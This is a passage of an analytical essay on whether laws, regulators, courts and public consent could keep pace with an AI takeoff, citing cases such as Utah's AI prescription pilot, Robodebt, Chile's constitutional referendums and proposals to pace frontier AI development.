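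GAO warned that its sample was not representative. The Cato Institute found a median of only 13 months, though its data include some rules that agencies issued all at once. In the same data, four workplace safety rules took a decade on average, and the agency responsible moved slowly because it expected industry to resist. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that the most economically important rules took 41 per cent longer than average. AI may therefore help least with the contested rules that matter most to a takeoff, such as those on who may practise medicine.

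Faster drafting might still let an agency work on more rules at once, if it has enough people to review them. DOT lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, in the year before ProPublica's report.

### The United Arab Emirates and Albania

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office and an AI system to help write and revise laws. Telecom Review reported that the government expected to cut the time for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment by up to 70 per cent, which would make the process up to about 3.3 times faster. *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, a note by the law firm Akin, describes this figure as the officials' projection.

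Nine months later the plan was still at an early stage. In January 2026 the government presented a paper at Davos that sets out a vision for the system, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that the paper puts clear and consistent law ahead of "faster law" and calls for human oversight. The UAE could well make laws faster than the United States with the same software. Its rulers do not need the consent of an elected parliament, so drafting probably takes up a larger share of the total time.

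Albania has a narrower use for AI. As a candidate for EU membership, it has to adopt EU law, and in late 2023 its prime minister, Edi Rama, said the government would use AI to translate that law and find the Albanian provisions that had to change. Language models suit this work because the EU law is already written and a lawyer can check each comparison separately. Albania had opened every part of its membership negotiations by November 2025, but there is no good estimate of how much AI contributed, because EU governments also had political reasons to move faster. Judging by earlier candidates, Albania will take much longer to establish independent courts than to translate EU law.

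In September 2025 Rama also named an AI system, Diella, as minister in charge of public contracts. The decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so Albania had not really put an AI in control of a ministry.

### Prescriptions in Utah

AI may save more time in applying rules to individual cases than in drafting them. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the terms. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

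A doctor's time still limits how fast the AI can prescribe for those first 100 patients, but mostly does not after that. The limit depends on the number of patients rather than a set date, so it ends sooner if more people use the service. A system that treated ten patients a day would reach the 500th in seven weeks, and one that treated 250 a day would reach the 500th in two days.

But 500 patients are too few to rule out rare mistakes. If there are no serious errors in *n* patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. After 500 patients, that is about one in 167. This may be good enough for acne cream, but for a drug that can kill, a regulator might want to rule out a rate above one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 patients without an error. Some side effects also take months to appear, however many patients use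 the drug.

Utah started its pilot without having to rewrite its medical licensing laws for every doctor and every drug. That is evidence against premise 3, because a government can allow a narrow use, watch the results and widen the permission in steps agreed in advance. The pilot is too recent to show whether the prescriptions are safe or whether other states will copy it.

### Fast enforcement of a mistake

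Software can check nearly all the people a regulator oversees, rather than the small share that regulators usually inspect. Many American lorries, for example, carry a device that records driving time, so a program could flag every driver who breaks the legal limit on the day it happens. Language models could extend such checks to rules that take some reading to enforce. In Utah, a model might go through the clinic's records each week to confirm that a doctor had reviewed the required sample.

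Cheap checks could also speed up approval, but only if they are accurate. A regulator that would notice a problem within a day, and could stop the activity at once, has less reason to spend years deciding whether to allow it.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system that became known as Robodebt to find people it thought it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The system compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not send payslips, the system treated them as having earned the same amount every fortnight.

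Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, lost their job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, their pay comes to 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The system would calculate that they had 13,000 dollars of unreported income for the second half, and would demand some of their benefits back.

Officials had been checking about 20,000 cases a year by hand, but by late 2016 the system was starting about 20,000 a week. The government admitted in court in November 2019 that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful, and a judge later found that it had wrongly claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a public inquiry reported that government lawyers had warned, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law.

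The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a missing document or a small unpaid fee, and the bill could reach tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it helped choose which claims to check with a computer model that took into account whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but many parents were still waiting for compensation years later.

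Neither scandal depended on advanced AI. Robodebt relied on simple division, and in the Netherlands people chose the harsh penalties and judges upheld them. But automation multiplied the damage a mistake could do before anybody stopped it. If an error takes six months to discover, a system that handles 20,000 cases a year will have applied it to 10,000 people, while one that handles 20,000 cases a week will have applied it to 520,000.

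A modern system could avoid Robodebt's mistake by asking for payslips and reading them. An agency can also correct a software error everywhere at once instead of retraining thousands of staff. In both countries, though, correction had to wait for someone with authority to admit the error, so faster administration is safe only if appeals and corrections speed up as well.

### People and opponents

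Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI could ever do without the people in a bureaucracy. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they describe a language model as a "social technology", a systematic way of reorganising relationships between people, like a market or a bureaucracy. They think it is a mistake to see large models as independent agents in the making, because someone who asks a model a question is dealing indirectly with the many people who wrote its training data. On this account, AI changes how officials, citizens and politicians deal with one another but leaves them all in place, and the results will be messy because both the technology and the society are complicated.

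The argument suggests that a model might write every letter in a benefits office while ministers still decided who deserved help and claimants still found ways to fight a refusal. Australia's Robodebt scheme fits this well, since most of what went wrong happened between ministers, lawyers and officials.

However, a takeoff would not require removing everyone from the bureaucracy. If AI did nine-tenths of the work and people made their decisions in a tenth of the time, government would run ten times faster with people still in charge. Farrell and Shalizi's argument gives more reason to expect surprises than to expect any particular speed. People who think AI will soon outperform officials at every task would also reject the argument's premise that a model is not on its way to becoming an agent.

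A second objection is that opponents have AI too. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, give the example of American companies moving from paper to digital records. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. Digital files should have made this cheaper, but there were far more of them, and litigants used the extra volume to burden their opponents. If AI lets both sides write ten times as much, neither gains an advantage and the judge has ten times as much to read. Curl and colleagues think the speed of judges and other human decision-makers limits how much faster the law can become without losing proper oversight.

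The same thing could happen to regulation. An agency might draft a rule in a day and then receive a 5,000-page objection that a trade association's AI had written overnight. The agency could use AI to answer it, but a judge might later have to decide whether the answer was good enough.

This objection is strongest where somebody wants to stop the decision. People rarely sue to block routine permits and renewals, so these could speed up a great deal. Courts and agencies can also limit the length of submissions. Curl and colleagues discuss reforms such as better case management, wider use of arbitration, and "sandboxes" in which firms can try new kinds of legal service under relaxed rules. These are all changes to formal rules, and a legislature or court could make most of them within a few years if lawyers did not block them.

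### How to measure the effect

To measure how much AI speeds up government, agencies would have to record when each stage of a rule began and ended, and where they used AI. In 2009 GAO found that agencies had little data even on how long staff worked on each rule. Publishing these records would help, but agencies may choose the easiest rules for AI, which would make it look faster than it is. A better test would pair similar rules and randomly choose one from each pair to draft with AI.

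Researchers should measure the time until people are following the rule, including any time an agency spends redoing work after losing in court. If drafting time fell by 90 per cent and the total hardly changed, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look right. If the average total fell from about four years to less than one, and courts overturned no more rules than before, premise 3 would be very hard to defend for this kind of institution. Researchers would have to report contested rules separately, because a large reduction in time for routine rules could hide that contested ones were as slow as ever.

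For administration and enforcement, independent experts could decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the AI's decisions. Robodebt would have done well on a test of speed alone, so the experts would need to measure how often the AI was wrong and how long the agency took to find and correct each kind of mistake.

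## Public consent and legitimacy

Even if AI could draft, administer and enforce any rule within a day, people would still have to understand the rule, argue about it and accept it. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, critics asked whether the system treated older patients unfairly and took enough account of medical urgency. It took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation to produce a new formula, which weighs ten variables and which doctors and patients widely praised. A computer can rank patients by any formula in seconds, so most of that time presumably went on deciding which formula to use.

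A defender of premise 3 could therefore accept that AI will soon write good laws quickly and still expect reform to go at a human pace.

### Participation, procedure and results

Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy, which they call input, throughput and output legitimacy.

| Source | Why people accept a rule | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Participation (input) | They had a say in it | Each person has to learn about the question and take part |
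| Fair procedure (throughput) | Whoever decided did so openly and fairly | Notice periods, hearings and appeals |
| Results (output) | It works | The effects have to appear, and people have to notice them |

Governments set the length of notice periods and hearings and could shorten them by decree, but people might then stop seeing the procedure as fair. How soon results appear depends on the reform. West German shoppers saw full shop windows the day after the 1948 currency reform, but patients might need years to know whether an anti-ageing drug worked.

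Participation depends on people's attention, which is hard to increase. Suppose a citizen spends an hour a week on public affairs and needs 45 minutes to form a considered view on a major question. They can consider about 70 questions a year, which is more than enough if the country faces 30. If a takeoff fitted ten years of change into one, the country might face 300, and citizens would have to ignore more than three-quarters of them or leave them to others.

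### How long constitutions take

Constitutions are a demanding test of how fast people can agree, because they set the rules for making other rules. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, took a random sample of the 806 national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 and found start and end dates for 148. The process took 16 months on average, with a median of 10. Japan's postwar constitution took eight months, while Myanmar's military rulers spent 17 years on the one they introduced in 2008. In February 1938 a new Romanian cabinet announced a constitution, published it, held a referendum and got the king's signature within 15 days, but Romanians had to vote aloud under a state of siege.

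Ten months is much shorter than a generation. But the researchers usually counted from when a government announced its plan or when voters elected the drafters, so the figure excludes any years of argument beforehand. It also doesn't include the time people took to obey the new rules.

Ginsburg and colleagues suspect that constitutions written very quickly or very slowly come mostly from undemocratic governments. The public has no time to organise during a fast process and loses interest in a slow one. A referendum doesn't prove that people had a real choice. In Ginsburg and colleagues' data, 47 of the 92 constitutions introduced by military regimes went to a popular vote.

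It is less clear how much public involvement improves the result. Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount (2008), in *The Citizen as Founder*, observed that people increasingly considered it essential to legitimacy but had remarkably little evidence of its effects. The political scientist Tofigh Maboudi and two co-authors later studied 138 constitutions introduced between 1974 and 2011, and found that countries tended to become more democratic afterwards if citizens had taken part, especially in the drafting. Participation may not have caused all of this change, since a government that already intends to share power is more likely to invite citizens to take part. If participation does matter most during drafting, a government that saves time by having AI write the draft might lose some of the benefit.

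Drafting a constitution quickly helps little if voters dislike the draft, as happened twice in Chile. After mass protests in 2019, 78 per cent of voters chose in October 2020 to replace the constitution dating from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. An elected convention wrote a new one in exactly a year, but 62 per cent of voters rejected it in September 2022. A second elected body then revised a draft by a committee of experts. In December 2023, 56 per cent voted against that version too, ending a four-year process, according to International IDEA's *Chileans reject draft constitution in second referendum* (2023). The political scientist Mariana Llanos told DW that the reasons were similar both times, as centrist voters thought the first draft was too left-wing and the second too right-wing.

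The 2020 vote had also overstated the demand for change. Voting was voluntary then and turnout was 51 per cent, so only about 40 per cent of registered voters voted for a new constitution. Voting was compulsory in the later referendums, and turnout was about 85 per cent.

If AI had written the first draft in a day, Chileans could have voted on it a year earlier, but they might still have rejected it. AI might have helped more by warning the convention which articles would lose votes. But opinion polls had shown the draft behind for months, and the delegates still didn't produce one that most voters would accept.

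### Reactions to decisions by algorithm

People might also object to AI's part in making a rule, whatever the rule says. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) builds on an experiment that Starke and Lünich ran in 2019, in which 572 people in Germany each read one of three accounts of how the EU might set its annual budget. Either politicians decided, an AI system decided alone, or the AI system made proposals for politicians to approve. The participants then rated the process on five-point scales.

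People rated AI on its own below politicians on every measure. When politicians approved the AI's proposals, however, people considered the process as fair as the usual one and liked the decision as much. They scored this arrangement lower only on the chance to take part, by about a quarter of a point, and politicians alone already scored just 1.9 out of 5 on that measure.

In the 2026 experiment, 1,205 Germans answered questions about choosing sites for wind turbines. Again, AI support for the decision made a small difference to the participation score and no clear difference to the other scores. The version without AI included a citizens' council, whereas the AI version gathered residents' views from data, so people may have been reacting to the missing council more than to the AI.

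Half of the participants also read that energy supply had become a matter of national security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This did not make them more willing to accept AI's involvement, which is weak evidence against the idea that emergencies lead the public to consent to new methods. But many people in the other half probably saw energy as a security issue already, which would have hidden some of the effect.

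These results suggest that most people would not reject a rule just because AI helped write it, as long as elected politicians approved it. But the participants were judging a short description and had nothing to lose. People may react differently to a decision to build a turbine behind their own house.

### Support in general and opposition nearby

Germans are more willing to accept wind farms in general than near their homes, according to surveys that Lünich and colleagues cite. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 81 per cent of Germans wanted wind power to expand faster. In an earlier survey, 50 per cent accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 per cent accepted one within 500 metres of their home. Lawsuits by residents and environmental groups can delay projects that most of the country supports.

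Data centres have faced the same problem and started with less goodwill. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed American data centres worth 64 billion dollars between May 2024 and March 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 cancellations in three months in early 2026, which suggests that the opposition has not died down.

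People who worry about AI still use it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026. This fits Amodei's distinction between individual and collective decisions. People can use a chatbot without asking anyone, but a developer needs a county's permission to build a data centre, and a few hundred angry residents may influence a county board more than a national opinion poll does. A developer can often find a more welcoming county, as xAI did when it put turbines across the state line. Local opposition is therefore more likely to delay a takeoff than to cap it, unless it spreads almost everywhere.

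Good results don't guarantee permission either. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways. Several cars had driven into a stretch of road closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

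California may have had good reason. Most of Waymo's miles were probably on city streets, so a low average crash rate doesn't show that the cars can cope with a closed freeway. An injury rate also doesn't capture failures such as a car ignoring the police. But the case shows that a technology can be much safer than people on average and still lose permission within days of a few strange mistakes. The same could happen to an AI system that makes fewer errors than doctors or judges, if its errors are ones no human would make.

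The regulators also withdrew only one permission and left the others in place. A week after the ban, the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Staged approval of this kind may let a technology spread faster than all-or-nothing approval, because a company loses less when it makes a mistake.

### Consent in advance, afterwards or not at all

People can delegate decisions instead of considering each one separately. In most rich countries, elected politicians have let a central bank set interest rates without asking voters each time. A legislature could similarly let a regulator widen an AI system's permissions whenever the system's error rate stays below an agreed limit. The public would then argue once, over the limit and who measures it, and later steps could follow as fast as the evidence came in. Utah's prescription pilot works roughly like this on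 a small scale. The arrangement lasts only while people trust the regulator, and that trust usually takes some years to earn.

Public consent can also come after a change has succeeded. Stockholm introduced a charge for driving into the city as a seven-month trial in January 2006, when only about a third of residents supported it. Traffic fell by around a fifth. In a referendum that September, a narrow majority voted to keep the charge, and within about five years support had reached roughly 70 per cent. If the city had held the vote before the trial, it would probably have lost. Stockholm is an unusually favourable example, because drivers could see emptier roads within days and the city could have switched the system off. People would find it much harder to judge a seven-month trial of AI in schools.

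Some governments make major changes without seeking public consent. The Meiji leaders transformed Japan without a popular vote, and several of today's autocracies have the money and the officials to deploy AI widely. A takeoff could begin in one permissive country, so voters elsewhere might have little say over when it starts.

However, even autocrats need some cooperation. The Chinese government dropped most of its zero-Covid rules in December 2022, soon after protests in several large cities, although the rules were also failing to contain the virus. A government that can ignore voters still has to worry about workers who have lost their jobs to AI, particularly if it needs other workers to build power stations for AI.

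### Using AI to speed up deliberation

AI might shorten public debate. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested on 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free discussion can make decisions legitimate.

The machine works with small groups. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then writes, say, 32 statements that might express what the group has in common. A second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winner. Members write criticisms, the system produces revised statements in the same way, and the group votes on those. One question takes about 15 minutes.

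People preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead, but the machine wrote its statements in seconds, while a mediator needed several minutes. Groups that used the machine were also less divided afterwards, while groups that talked without a mediator were not. The revised statements tended to give minority views more weight than their share of the group would suggest.

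The volunteers in this experiment had nothing at stake, and a group that agrees on a paragraph about the voting age might not agree on whose hospital to close. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the critic Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. On this view, a system that searches for the most agreeable statement may hide a disagreement that people need to have. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the experiment with a less encouraging survey of 1,850 Germans about using AI for such tasks, though they judged the idea without seeing what an AI could produce.

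The machine also saves the mediator's time more than anyone else's. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, point out that members still have to read, write and come back for the next round. They propose letting AI agents take part on people's behalf instead. An agent interviews its user, remembers the answers, and joins debates while the user is doing something else. The user can correct anything the agent wrote.

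Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, only eight ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but the agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. In one debate, 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic, but interviews take up the time that the system was meant to save. These results suggest that delegating to an AI can produce what looks like mass participation when few people are taking part, though the platform is small and better models may represent people more faithfully.

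A reform is more likely to last if the people who lost the vote accept it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to encourage this acceptance in an experiment with 181 people. An AI interviewed some of them for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on questions such as the minimum wage. Some then explored a display of other people's predicted positions and listened to recordings of the experiences behind them. All participants saw decisions that went against their preferences, but those who had used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. Using the display did not consistently make them more eager to talk to people who disagreed with them.

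The AI carried out more than 90 of these interviews in two days, which human interviewers could not have done. It could in principle interview a whole country in one evening, since it can talk to everyone at once. Each citizen would still need 45 minutes, plus time to listen to others, but that would take days, whereas the kidney consultation took 20 years. AI could remove most of the waiting from public consultation if people were willing to give up the time and then abide by the result, but none of these experiments tested whether they would.

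### Slowing AI down on purpose

Some people see public consent as an obstacle they would like to remove, while others want to use it to slow AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

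A fixed wait would matter more as AI research became faster. If a company needs *g* days to build each much stronger model and then has to wait *w* days before using it for research, the number of rounds it can complete in a year is

365 / (*g* + *w*).

Suppose a round takes 180 days at first. A 90-day wait would cut the number of rounds from about two a year to 1.4. If AI later reduced the building time to ten days, the company could complete 36 rounds a year without the wait but fewer than four with it. However fast its AI became, the company could complete at most about four rounds a year with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait.

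The wait would cap the capability takeoff, which otherwise depends very little on outside institutions. A company might get around it by making many small improvements instead of one large one, so its effect would depend heavily on how the law defined "much stronger". The wait would also do little good if companies in other countries didn't have to observe it. Ninety days would give experts time to test a model, but it is less than a third of the median time for writing a constitution, so it would leave little time for the public to debate what should happen next.

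David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. A large company can afford evaluators and compliance staff, while a new competitor may not be able to, and Anthropic would probably have some influence over the definitions. But the wait would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up. Because capture usually protects a leader's advantage, the objection applies more to the plan's paperwork than to the wait. The plan could also both help Anthropic and make AI safer.

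American states have already passed milder laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) notes that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, but these don't begin until 2028.

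None of these laws makes a developer wait before training or using a model, so they are unlikely to do much to slow a takeoff directly. They could make later restrictions easier to agree on, because legislators would have incident reports and audits to argue from. That would help with the choice between acting early and waiting for proof, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", but the evidence will take time. The first audits under the Illinois law will come at least 17 months after its passage, which is longer than AI takes to transform industry in *AI 2027*.

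### Conflict over a takeoff that hasn't happened

Public resistance could begin before an AI takeoff does. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people's expectation of a takeoff could cause enough conflict to redirect, delay or prevent it. Jedlička calls this possible upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before a "technological singularity", a point at which AI advances beyond human control or understanding.

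Widespread belief that a takeoff was coming would tend to make it less likely. This is the opposite of a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If enough people believed that AI was about to take their jobs or escape control, they might strike, vote for a ban or sabotage data centres, and the takeoff they feared might not happen. Jedlička points to small early examples, including hunger strikes outside AI companies and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which won limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812.

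But those machine-breakers did not stop industrialisation, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Expectations can also speed up AI. Investors pay for data centres because they expect huge returns, and governments that fear a rival's takeoff may try to start their own first. People who depend on AI for their income, or who have grown attached to it, could form a movement to defend it. Jedlička leaves open which side would win and when, partly because revolutions are so hard to predict. In Granovetter's model, for example, two groups with almost the same opinions can behave in completely different ways.

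The argument therefore gives no estimate of how long a takeoff would last, but it weakens one assumption behind the fast view. A company that keeps its best model inside a data centre can continue its research without the public's consent, but only as long as the public doesn't stop it. The July letter and Amodei's plan were both responses to expectations about what AI would do next. If voters came to share those expectations, a government could order a halt to training as quickly as Germany shut down its oldest reactors after Fukushima.
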